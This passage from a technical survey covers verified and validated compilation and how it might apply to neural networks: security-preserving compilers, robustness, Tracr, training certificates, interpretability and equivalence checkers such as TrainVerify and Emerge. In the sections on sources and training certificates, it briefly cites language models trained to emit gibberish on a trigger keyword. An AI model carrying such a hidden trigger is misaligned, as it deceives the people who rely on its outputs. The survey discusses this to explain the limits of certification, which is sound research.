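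It would be too strict to require the source and the target to leak exactly the same events, since removing an unnecessary memory access changes the leakage without revealing anything. What matters is whether the target distinguishes two secrets that the source does not. For inputs a and b that differ only in their secrets, the requirement is

leak_S(a) = leak_S(b) ⟹ leak_T(a) = leak_T(b)

where leak_S and leak_T are the leakage of the source and the target. This holds, for example, whenever one can calculate the target's leakage from the source's. Laporte's table fails the test because the source's arithmetic leaks nothing, but the target's address differs from letter to letter.

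An ordinary simulation relates one source execution to one target execution, but this requirement involves two of each. Barthe and colleagues adapted the existing proofs fairly easily for some passes. For the hardest passes, they used a method from *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) that relates all four executions at once.

The team found that CompCert 3.4 did not preserve constant-time programming. The x86 processors it targeted have no instruction to convert an unsigned 32-bit integer to a floating-point number, so CompCert used the signed conversion and added a branch for numbers of 2³¹ or more. It also added branches when comparing 64-bit integers on 32-bit processors, because it compared the lower halves only if necessary. The team changed the compiler to avoid these branches and proved that every pass of the modified version preserves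 the property.

The guarantee still depends on the choice of leakage events. Modern processors guess the outcome of a branch and start executing instructions before they know whether they guessed right. Even if they discard the results, the memory accesses may leave traces in the cache. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stronger property that accounts for this speculative execution, and proves that a small compiler preserves it. The compiler uses simplified versions of important passes from the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code.

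Translation validation can protect security properties too. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, use this program as an example:

```
x = read_secret()
y = 42
z = y - 41
x = x * (z - 1)
```

The compiler replaces the last two lines with `z = 1` and `x = 0`. Suppose an attacker can see the final values of the variables, so these must be the same for every secret. The validator considers two copies of the source and two of the target, where the copies in each pair have different secrets, and an automaton that detects violations. The simulation relation requires each target copy to be in the same state as the corresponding source copy, with y equal to 42 before the third line and z equal to 1 before the fourth. An SMT solver can check that every step preserves this relation.

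Namjoshi and Tabajara also require every violation in the target to match a violation in the source. If they required only that a secure source have a secure target, a program that already had a minor leak would lose all protection. For example, a source that stops whenever its key is invalid reveals whether the key is valid, which violates noninterference. A compiler could then delete the assignment that erases the key without breaking the rule.

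Security can be much harder to check than correctness, even for the deletion of dead assignments. Deng and Namjoshi (2016), in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, show that a program can check the correctness of such a deletion in polynomial time, but that its security is undecidable in general. Let R be any program without inputs or outputs, let h be a secret, and let the attacker see the final value of l:

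```
source:  R;  l = h;  l = 0
target:  R;  l = h
```

If R terminates, the target reveals h and the source does not. If R runs forever, neither program reaches the assignments. A validator that always gave the right answer would therefore decide whether R terminates, which is impossible in general.

Deng and Namjoshi instead changed the optimization so that it deletes a dead assignment only when an analysis shows that this creates no new leak. If a program overwrites a password first with 0 and then with 5, the compiler may delete the assignment of 0 but must keep the assignment of 5. It might also keep assignments that it could safely delete.

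The same problem arises when a compiler gives every assignment its own variable, a conversion that modern compilers rely on. The password goes into x1 and the 0 that should erase it goes into x2, so the password remains in memory. Constant propagation doesn't have this problem, because every variable keeps the value it had in the source.

### Hostile code and full abstraction

Compiler correctness theorems usually cover a complete program, but programs often run alongside other people's code. Suppose a source module stores a PIN in a private variable and returns only whether a guess is right. The source language may prevent other modules from reading the variable, but after compilation an attacker could link the module with machine code that reads the PIN from memory. No source program corresponds to this attack, so the correctness theorem does not apply.

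To cover such attacks, researchers require the compiler to preserve properties in every context, meaning whatever code surrounds the program. Let C be any source context, D any target context, and C[S] the source program S running in C. For a property π, the requirement is

(for every C, C[S] has π) ⟹ (for every D, D[T] has π)

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) studies this requirement for trace properties and several classes of hyperproperty. For a trace property, it is enough to show that any behaviour an attacker can provoke in the target is also possible in some source context. Garg, Hriţcu and colleagues explain in *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation* (2017) that proving this can require translating a whole hostile context back into the source language. For properties whose violations appear after finitely many steps, they expect it to be enough to construct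 a source context from the finite part of the execution that contains the violation.

An older standard is full abstraction. A compiler is fully abstract if two source programs are indistinguishable in every source context exactly when their translations are indistinguishable in every target context. This would protect the PIN, because if no source context can distinguish a module with the PIN 1234 from one with the PIN 5678 (perhaps because the module locks before anyone can guess), no machine code can distinguish their translations.

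However, full abstraction compares translations with each other, not with their sources. Suppose source functions accept only true or false, while target functions accept any integer and represent true as 1 and false as 0. A compiler translates every function correctly for these two inputs but makes every function send the same message over the network for all other inputs. Two translations differ exactly when their sources differ, so the compiler is fully abstract. It also translates every complete program correctly, because no source program passes a 2. Yet if an attacker passes a 2 to a function specified never to use the network, the function sends the message.

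Even a specification that compilation preserves may need to be rewritten for the target program. The source `x = x + 1` satisfies the specification "if x is n beforehand, x is n + 1 afterwards, and no other variable changes". In the target, a memory cell represents x, and the code also changes two registers that the specification does not mention. *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (Abate, Liotati and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to derive a specification of the target from the proof about the source. The simulation records which memory cell represents each variable and which registers the target may overwrite.

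### Robustness of a classifier

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "dog", with a confidence between 0 and 1. It is robust if small changes to the input do not change the class. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) distinguishes local from global robustness. Local robustness concerns the inputs near one chosen input. Once we know the class of that input, we can judge every other execution on its own, so local robustness is a trace property.

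Global robustness concerns every pair of nearby inputs and is therefore a hyperproperty. It would be hopeless to require the same class for all such pairs. If we gradually change a picture of a cat into one of a dog, the class must change somewhere, and the pictures just before and after that point are almost identical. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider only pairs for which the network is confident both times. For a distance ε and a confidence threshold κ, they require

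‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > κ and conf(x′) > κ ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

The tool verifies this by following two inputs through the network together and tracking how far apart the results can be. It can handle networks with 500 ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, whereas the previous best method was limited to 15. Tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons.

Global robustness is subset-closed, because only a pair of executions can violate it. If a network refines a reference object that is globally robust, the network is too, and nobody has to compare pairs of its executions again. (An approximate match preserves less.)

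The refinement must treat confidence as observable, though. Suppose κ is 0.9 and the reference object classifies two nearby inputs as "cat" with confidence 0.95 and "dog" with confidence 0.6. The property allows this because one confidence is below the threshold. A network that gives the same classes with confidences 0.95 and 0.97 violates the property, even if it assigns every input the same class as the reference object does.

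To preserve robustness, the refinement must also cover slightly altered inputs. Two classifiers can give the same class and confidence for every picture in a test set but differ on slightly altered pictures outside it.

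## What could serve as the source for a learned model

A proof about a compiled program starts from a source that somebody wrote. For a neural network, people first have to choose what to use as the source, and this choice determines what a certificate could guarantee.

### The argument by analogy

The argument for certifying networks as people certify compiled programs has four premises:

- A property of the source passes to any target that corresponds to it.
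- The learned model has a source with a known property.
- People can check the correspondence step by step at a feasible cost.
- The errors of the steps stay within the property's margin, which is how far the outputs can move before the property fails.

If all four conditions are true, the model has the property. Compilers can satisfy them. Refinement preserves many properties, and a programmer wrote the source and can reason about it. Validators check many translations with a reasonable amount of computation, and the steps have no errors because a simulation relation holds exactly.

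Networks usually match a reference only approximately, so whether they choose the same answer can depend on the margin between the reference's scores. Suppose a reference classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 4. A network whose scores both differ from these by less than 0.5 also chooses "cat". If each of 40 layers adds at most 0.01 to the final error, the total is at most 0.4 and the network still chooses "cat". But layers can magnify the errors they receive. If every layer may double the incoming error and then add 0.01, the bound after 40 layers is about 11 billion.

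None of this matters unless the model has a suitable source. There are five main candidates:

- a reference implementation of the same model
- a larger or earlier network
- a program that somebody compiles into weights
- the training data together with the training objective
- a readable algorithm that somebody recovers from the weights.

### Another version of the network

Engineers often have two implementations of one model, a simple one that defines the calculation and a fast one that spreads it over many processors. The simple one can serve as the source, and tools such as TrainVerify check that the fast one computes the same function. However, people know only which formulas the simple version evaluates, not how a model with those formulas and billions of trained weights will behave. A correct fast version will reproduce any dangerous advice the simple one gives.

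A larger network can serve as the source for a compressed one, which takes fewer resources to run because, for example, it stores each weight with fewer digits. The known property is usually a test result, such as 97% accuracy on 10,000 images. A proof of correspondence adds little to such a result, because anyone who has the compressed network can run the test again. The proof is worth the effort only if the known property also covers inputs that nobody has tried, and such properties are rare for networks. Athavale and colleagues, for instance, could verify global robustness only for very small networks.

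Another disadvantage of using an earlier version of a model as the source is that developers retrain models to change their behaviour, so the new version should not match the old one on every input.

As with compilers, a guarantee covers only whether the result corresponds to its source, so any faults in the source carry over. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. An exact copy of such a model would also produce gibberish, and a certificate that the copy corresponds to the original would still be correct.

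### A program compiled into weights

A network certainly has a source if somebody writes a program and then turns it into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, *Tracr*, that does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and its layers read these vectors and add to them. An attention layer computes a weighted average of values from different positions. An MLP layer processes each position separately, much as an ordinary network would.

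Tracr's source language, RASP, has operations that correspond to both kinds of layer. This program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

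Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and works out which values each can produce, which is possible because the set of letters and the length of the input are limited. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention layer and places each layer after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets entries in the vectors that no other variable may use. Finally, Tracr writes out the weights.

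For this program, the vectors have 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` have one each. For the input "xacx", the two layers that do the work produce these values:

| Layer | Entry | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This gives a simulation relation in which, after each layer, the new entry equals the value of the variable with the same name. The relation holds for every permitted input, and nobody has to search for it because Tracr assigned the entries. The match is not exact, because an attention layer cannot give any position a weight of zero. Tracr gives an unselected letter e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times the weight of a selected one, which is far too small to matter. Tracr is not a verified compiler, so a bug in it could still break the correspondence.

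But a network compiled in this way has learned nothing and can do only what the program could already do. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr so that researchers could test methods for interpreting networks on ones whose workings are known. RASP cannot express the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words, and the team expects that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

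Even a little training can disturb the correspondence. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled network that sorts numbers and trained a matrix to compress its vectors into fewer dimensions. The training penalized wrong outputs and differences between the compressed network's layer outputs and the original's. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

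The original network stores the place where each number belongs by setting one of several entries to 1. The compressed network seems to store it as the size of a single entry. A different simulation relation might still match the two, just as a compiler proof can match a variable that has moved from memory to a register, but someone would have to find that relation.

Language models can now write weights too. Goworek and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle has to return a ball. Astra wrote one in a single reply, without running any code, and only about 4% of the weights were nonzero. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The team concluded that such networks are in effect compiled programs.

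A source is easiest to get for tasks that hardly need a network. Recognizing handwritten digits has no obvious program to compile, and Astra's networks for it classified about 50% of the test images correctly. A trained network of the same design reached 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%. For the games, the team also asked models to write their strategy as ordinary code, which scored higher than the networks.

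### Why training is not a translation

Some people describe training as compilation. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, for example, calls learning "a compiler whose source is data". The source would then be the training data together with the objective, which defines the loss that training is meant to reduce. Andrej Karpathy's essay "Software 2.0", which Boykis (2017) discusses, describes training more accurately. People specify constraints on the program they want, such as example inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that satisfies them.

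Many different programs can satisfy the same constraints. Take the small network that computes the difference between two numbers, and let the weight on its second unit vary:

output = max(0, x − y) + w · max(0, y − x)

The correct rule needs w = 1. Suppose x is at least as large as y in every training example. The second term is then always 0, so the output is right whatever w is. Training changes a weight according to its effect on the loss, and w has no effect, so it keeps its random starting value. One run might start with w = 0.3 and another with w = −2. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but for the input (3, 7), where the right answer is 4, the first returns 1.2 and the second returns −8.

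Goworek and colleagues describe the same effect in game-playing networks. If a kind of object never appeared in a given cell of the board during training, the weights for that input stayed at their small starting values.

In terms of refinement, the training data resemble a source with undefined behaviour on every input outside the examples. A network that fits the examples is a correct translation of this source even if it fails on every other input. Trained networks usually do much better than this on new inputs, but refinement does not explain why. Training also does not guarantee correct answers on the examples, since it lowers an average loss and can leave some of them wrong.

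Treating training as a chain of steps does not help, because each step is supposed to change the network's behaviour. Compiler passes can be chained because each preserves the behaviour of the program it receives. Consider a network with a single weight w that outputs w · x and should return 2 for the input 1. If w starts at 0 and the loss is (w − 2)², the slope of the loss is −4. A step of size 0.1 raises w to 0.4, which lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56 and changes the output for every input except 0. Preserving the first network's behaviour would also be pointless, because its weights are usually random.

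### Certificates of a training run

A training run can still be compared with the procedure that the developer claims to have followed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system for certifying that a run followed the claimed procedure. For each update, the system records the data, along with short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after. The optimizer's state consists of the other numbers that the training program carries from one update to the next.

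The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, so a developer cannot secretly swap the weights in between. The system also replays a random sample of updates, about 1% in the experiments, and checks that the declared rule gives the recorded result. At that rate, the chance of missing all of 500 false updates is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, but the chance of missing a single false update is 99%.

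Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main test, on a 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a small protected program that signs the records. Another approach, which takes more computation, is to prove every update cryptographically. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report that proving took 17 to 31 seconds per update for a limited form of further training, but that anyone can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

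These certificates are useful for checking, for example, whether a developer trained a model on the questions later used to test it. They show how the developer made the model, but not what the model does. If a developer declares training data that teach a model to produce gibberish after a keyword, the certificate is valid but the model still has the fault. The networks with w = 0.3 and w = −2 could also both have valid certificates.

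### A source recovered from the weights

The remaining possibility is to extract a readable algorithm from the finished network and use it as the source. Deriving the source from the target is not circular, because a proof that the two correspond does not depend on which came first. If people can establish a property of the algorithm and prove that the network corresponds to the algorithm, the network has the property too.

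In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this task to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A variable corresponds to a neuron (a single entry of an activation) or to a combination of neurons.

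A board of 100 cells, each empty or occupied, has about 10³⁰ possible states, so nobody could examine the network's response to each one. Reverse engineers can't test ordinary software on every input either, so they read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. The network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, so it may be possible to understand the network by studying them.

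In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah also says that training turns an objective directly into weights and that there was "never anything like source code in the middle". Someone reverse engineering a trained network therefore can't assume that a readable program once existed, whereas with a binary they know that one did.

Recovering a source program works well when there was one to begin with. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn Tracr-compiled weights back into RASP. More than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two language models, which translated it into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The language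 models also recovered programs from weaker networks, including one that scored only 1 point, and these programs matched their networks in every tested state, reproducing their flaws.

Those tests are strong evidence but not a proof, and the match can depend on the inputs. For a Breakout network written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, exact rules were possible only for boards that can occur in the game, so a certificate would have to specify which boards it covers.

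Trained networks are harder to read, although researchers have recovered algorithms from a few small ones. Goworek and colleagues trained a network on Whac-A-Mole, a game in which the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game from the weights alone. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to choose the action that normally does nothing.

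In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a network trained to sort photos into ten classes of vehicles and animals. Opus correctly found that the four vehicle outputs formed a group. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus found the group again, but all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. It had apparently relied on the usual order of the classes in a well-known dataset. Such mistakes would do no harm if a checker rejected them, as one would reject a faulty compiler certificate.

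A more basic objection is that a network's activations may not divide neatly into variables. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. In small experimental networks, five features can share two dimensions. Olah warns that until researchers can untangle these combinations, a network they have studied could suddenly show behaviour they didn't know about. He expects any interesting real network to be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but not necessarily impossible.

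Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that networks contain a readable mechanism. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could explain how a network recognizes a pedestrian, people would have solved pedestrian recognition long ago. Astra's poor results on handwritten digits fit this view.

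They argue, in part, that nobody could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. This is less of a problem for certification, because the source can be long as long as somebody can establish the property in question. Large programs have millions of lines, and a proof can cover code that no one person has read in full.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is more serious. They argue that much of a network's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and that a compressed explanation leaves these out. An algorithm that omits them would not correspond to the network on those inputs. A certificate could exclude such inputs, but failures on them are often the most dangerous.

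## Checking that two implementations of a model compute the same function

A model's simple implementation and its fast one use the same weights or follow the same training procedure, so they should compute the same function. Translation validation needs few changes to work here because somebody wrote the source, every operation has a mathematical definition, and the software that produced the fast version often has a record of what it changed.

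### Tensors, graphs and a missing sum

Networks compute with tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes, such as vectors (one axis) and matrices (two). A computation graph describes a calculation on tensors. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product, and each edge carries a tensor from one operation to the next. The graph of a training step computes the network's outputs, then how each weight affects the loss (the backward pass), and then the updated weights. These graphs usually have no loops, so a checker can follow them from inputs to outputs without finding loop invariants.

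A large model does not fit on one processor. Engineers give different processors different training examples, different layers or different parts of the same tensor, and often combine all three methods. Take this matrix product:

```
X = | 1  2 |     W = | 5  6 |     XW = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

The top left entry of XW is 1 · 5 + 2 · 7 = 19. Suppose processor 1 receives the first column of X and the first row of W, and processor 2 receives the second column and the second row. They compute:

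```
processor 1:  |  5   6 |     processor 2:  | 14  16 |
              | 15  18 |                   | 28  32 |
```

Adding the two results entry by entry gives XW. This works for matrices of any size, because each entry of the product is a sum that the processors can divide between them:

Σₖ Xᵢₖ Wₖⱼ = (sum over processor 1's k) + (sum over processor 2's k)

An operation called all-reduce adds the partial results and gives the total to every processor. If an engineer leaves it out, processor 1 continues with 5 instead of 19. The program doesn't crash, because the matrix still has the right shape. How the results should be combined also depends on how the matrices are split. If each processor receives all of X and one column of W, it computes a complete column of XW, and the columns should be placed side by side.

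*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs of this general kind in the records of three training frameworks. One bug, in Megatron-LM, affected runs that split a long text across several processors. The code multiplied the loss by the number of processors to offset a later division. An option replaced that division with a different one but left the multiplication in place. With two processors per text, the computed weight changes were twice the correct size.

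Tests can miss such errors. Rounding makes the two implementations differ slightly even when both are correct, so a small discrepancy may or may not be a bug. Nobody can run the simple version at full scale on a single processor for comparison, and a smaller run may not trigger a bug that appears at full scale.

### How TrainVerify checks a training step

TrainVerify compares the graph of the simple version, the source, with the graph of the distributed version, the target. If f and g are the functions that they compute, it tries to prove that

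g(x) = f(x) for every input x

It first replaces every number in both graphs with a symbol. The top-left entry of the source's product becomes x₁₁w₁₁ + x₁₂w₂₁, and processor 1's partial result becomes x₁₁w₁₁. An SMT solver can compare such formulas for all values at once. The symbols stand for real numbers, so rounding does not affect the comparison.

The checker also needs a record of which tensors correspond. TrainVerify gets this from lineage, a record of how the pieces of each split tensor fit together. In the example, the lineage shows that the two pieces of X belong side by side and that the two partial products add up to XW. Lineage has much the same role as a compiler's certificate. nnScaler, the framework that splits the model, normally discards this information, so Lu and colleagues changed the framework to keep it.

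TrainVerify then cuts both graphs into stages at tensors that have lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and proves that the outputs do. If the all-reduce is missing from the example, the solver has to prove

x₁₁w₁₁ = x₁₁w₁₁ + x₁₂w₂₁

This fails, for instance, when x₁₂ and w₂₁ are both 1, and TrainVerify reports the stage along with a counterexample. If every stage passes, the final outputs correspond, by the same induction as in a simulation proof. TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel, because each check assumes only what another check has to prove and the graph has no cycles.

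The tensors are still far too large for a solver. In the largest Llama 3 model, a layer's activation has 16,384 entries for each position in the text. A product of two square matrices of that width has about 268 million entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. But the entries all follow the same formula and differ only in the numbers they use, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors before checking them, a step called shape reduction. It looks for the smallest sizes that still fit together and keep every operation meaningful. For example, an axis that the program sums over must keep at least two entries so that there is something to add.

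Lu and colleagues prove that the result carries over to the full sizes. For sums, two operations that combine any two numbers in the same way also combine any longer list in the same way. For other operations, the proof relies on the regular pattern in which they read their inputs, and the proof sketch concludes that if one output entry always agrees, all of them do. A regular pattern alone would not guarantee this, because "copy entry i" and "copy entry 0" both follow regular patterns but in general agree only on entry 0. The theorem therefore also depends on which operations language models use. TrainVerify has special rules for some that do not fit, such as looking up a word's vector in a table.

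The team checked training plans for two families of models:

| Model (B = billion weights) | Layers | Processors in the plan | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 27 | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 60 | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 61 | 2,048 | 31 hours |

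Two days is long for a compiler check but short compared with the training it protects. Lu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 took about three months on up to 16,000 processors and cost about $100 million. Because of shape reduction, the checking time hardly depends on the width of the layers or the length of the text, but it grows with the number of layers and with how finely the engineers split the work.

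TrainVerify also detected all 14 real bugs that the team reproduced on a small configuration, each within a minute. It found new faults in nnScaler too. In one, the framework split a text between processors but did not split the table of positions to match, so each processor treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

The proof still relies on several things that TrainVerify does not check. nnScaler produces both graphs, so a fault in the code they share could affect both and go unnoticed. The proof also relies on handwritten symbolic versions of each operation. The lineage of the model's inputs and outputs is part of the statement being proved, so an error there could result in proving the wrong theorem, whereas an error in the lineage of intermediate values would normally make a stage fail.

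Users can also permit departures from the source. DeepSeek-V3 sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, and the distributed version limits which ones can be selected in order to reduce communication. If the user allows this, TrainVerify replaces the restricted selection with the unrestricted one before checking, so the proof does not cover the selection used in the real run.

### Rules about whole tensors

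*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* presents Scalify, a faster checker built by Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Scalify tracks facts about whole tensors, such as "this tensor is split along its first axis" or "these are partial results that still need adding", instead of writing out a formula for each entry. It derives new facts using hand-written rules, for example that a product split along the summed axis gives partial results, and that an all-reduce turns partial results into complete ones. It combines these rules with an e-graph, which groups equal expressions, and reuses its results for layers with the same structure.

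Two matrices can have the same shape and contain the same numbers but arrange them differently. If a matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), exchanging its rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Refilling a 3-by-2 matrix with the same numbers in reading order gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). A bug in one of Amazon's frameworks mixed up two layouts in a similar way. Scalify tracks each axis by name through such steps, so it can tell the two results apart.

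Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor. Zulkifli and colleagues compare this with the days that TrainVerify took, but TrainVerify checked an entire training step spread across 8,192 processors, whereas Scalify checked the graph for running a finished model across 32 processor cores. Scalify also detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the team reproduced and five new ones in Amazon's software. The two it missed were outside the graph. It can raise a false alarm when verifying a correct graph needs a rule that nobody has written.

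*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Entangle, a system that also proves refinement by repeated rewriting. Its developers evaluated it on GPT and Llama 3. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists some of Entangle's hand-written rules. One rule covers the split product from the example above, for matrices of any compatible size.

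A wrong rule could make any of these checkers accept a wrong graph. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same danger in XLA, Google's compiler for tensor programs, which applies hundreds of algebraic rewrite rules. TensorRight proves a rule correct once for every tensor the rule could apply to, so it is closer to a verified compiler than to translation validation.

The difficulty is that a rule can be correct for vectors and wrong for matrices. Suppose the source keeps the first half of a tensor along each axis, while the target keeps every second entry. Both then set to zero every entry whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0. For the vector (a, b, c, d), the source obtains (a, b) and then (a, 0), and the target obtains (a, c) and then (a, 0). For a 4 × 4 matrix Y, the results are:

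```
source:  | Y00  Y01 |     target:  | Y00  Y02 |
         | Y10   0  |              | Y20   0  |
```

Only the entry with both indices equal to 1 has become zero, so the rule is wrong. Checking each number of axes separately would never end. Arora and colleagues prove that each rule has a limit beyond which adding axes cannot reveal a new error. They calculate this limit and use an SMT solver to check every case up to it, without fixing the lengths of the axes.

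TensorRight examined 175 rules from XLA, expressed 121 of them in its own language and proved 115 correct, almost all within a second each. The best earlier automatic system in the comparison verified 16, and only for tensors of fixed size. Proofs can also let a compiler optimize more. XLA's developers had restricted one rule about padding because, in the words of a comment in the code, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general version of that rule correct.

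The compiler must eventually turn these graphs into instructions for particular hardware. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, prove that a piece of tensor code and the hardware commands that replace it compute the same result. Their method lines up the loops on the two sides, which a person has to guide, and then relates where each side stores its data, much as Necula's table does for GCC. Their hardest example, a single network layer, involves 29 loops nested up to seven deep.

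### Rules accepted on tests

Two teams may also write the same model independently. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference versions of many language models, and vLLM contains faster versions for serving users. Neither comes from the other through a known series of steps, so it is hard to write all the rules needed to compare them in advance. Zhan and colleagues built a checker, Emerge, that finds the rules automatically.

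Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for tensors with matching values. In GPT-2, for example, Transformers computes b + ac, where c is a weight matrix. vLLM uses a different operation and stores the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. When Emerge sees that the results match, it proposes a general rule:

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

It then validates the rule and applies it wherever it fits, including in later layers. If it can express both sides precisely, it tries to prove the rule with an SMT solver. Otherwise it tests the rule on random inputs. It does this for fused attention kernels, for example, which perform many operations in one step and whose inner workings are not visible to the checker.

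The team compared the two libraries' versions of models from five families. Emerge reported that all five pairs were equivalent, taking between 11 seconds and about six minutes per pair. The runs used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it, of which 64 had proofs and 22 had only passed tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule lead to a wrong result. But an "equivalent" verdict that relies on a tested rule is not a proof, and the tested rules cover some of the most complicated code.

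Numerical tolerance is another weakness. By default, Emerge treats values as matching if they differ by no more than about 0.01. A rule must then confirm any match between operations inside the graph, but for inputs and weights the numerical match is the only evidence. Two weight matrices whose entries all differ by 0.005 could therefore pass as the same matrix. If a layer uses these weights to sum 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and the differences all have the same sign, the results differ by about 20.

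Emerge is more convincing as a way to find bugs, because developers can confirm each report. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs. Two of the three it missed were in branches that the test inputs never reached, and the third involved how the software loads weights, which happens outside the graph. It also found eight new problems, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, vLLM left out a correction that the first Qwen model needs for long texts. Such a bug doesn't affect the output on short inputs, so a comparison that uses only those could report the two versions as equivalent.

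### Rounding and the code below the graph

TrainVerify proves equality in exact arithmetic, but processors round their results, so grouping the terms of a sum differently can change its value. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many training runs use, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. TrainVerify would accept either calculation as a translation of the other.

Such differences are usually small, but some programs depend on the rounding. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes code that rounds a number x to 16 bits and subtracts the result from x to find the rounding error. XLA skipped the rounding and kept the number at 32 bits, so the compiled code computed x − x. All 131,072 results were 0, although at least 93.7% should have been nonzero. A checker that reasons only in exact arithmetic would miss this bug, because without rounding the answer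 is always 0.

One can instead estimate how often compilation changes a model's answer. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates random small variations of an input and compares the labels predicted by the original and compiled models. If 1% of the variations change the label, 100 tests will still find no change about 37% of the time. ProCerDCL therefore keeps testing until it can decide, within a chosen risk of error, whether the rate of changes is acceptable, or until it reaches a limit. With a threshold of 0.1%, it accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected four and left 19 undecided. Each result applies only to variations of one input, and an accepted case may still include some changed labels.

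The proofs about graphs also don't cover the step in which the compiler generates machine instructions. Cano and colleagues describe how Google tests that step in XLA. Their tools generate programs, run them in several ways and compare the results within a tolerance. AI agents help to find and fix bugs. By November 2026 this work had led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and 43% of the defects were in the lowest level of code generation. That share partly reflects where the team looked, but a graph checker such as Scalify would not have detected those bugs. One of them resembled the missing all-reduce but occurred inside a single operation. The compiled code overwrote partial sums instead of adding to them, and a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100.

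### What equality leaves open

TrainVerify represents the weights with symbols too, so its theorem holds for any weights, even random ones. The theorem therefore gives no information about whether a particular model behaves well.

A proof of equality is still useful for safety because developers may test a model on one implementation and serve it to users on another. Without a check, the tests are weaker evidence about the model that people use. A proof lets the test results carry over, as long as rounding does not change the answers. It cannot help when engineers remove some of the weights or store them with fewer digits, because the two versions then compute different functions even in exact arithmetic.

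## Measuring how far two networks differ

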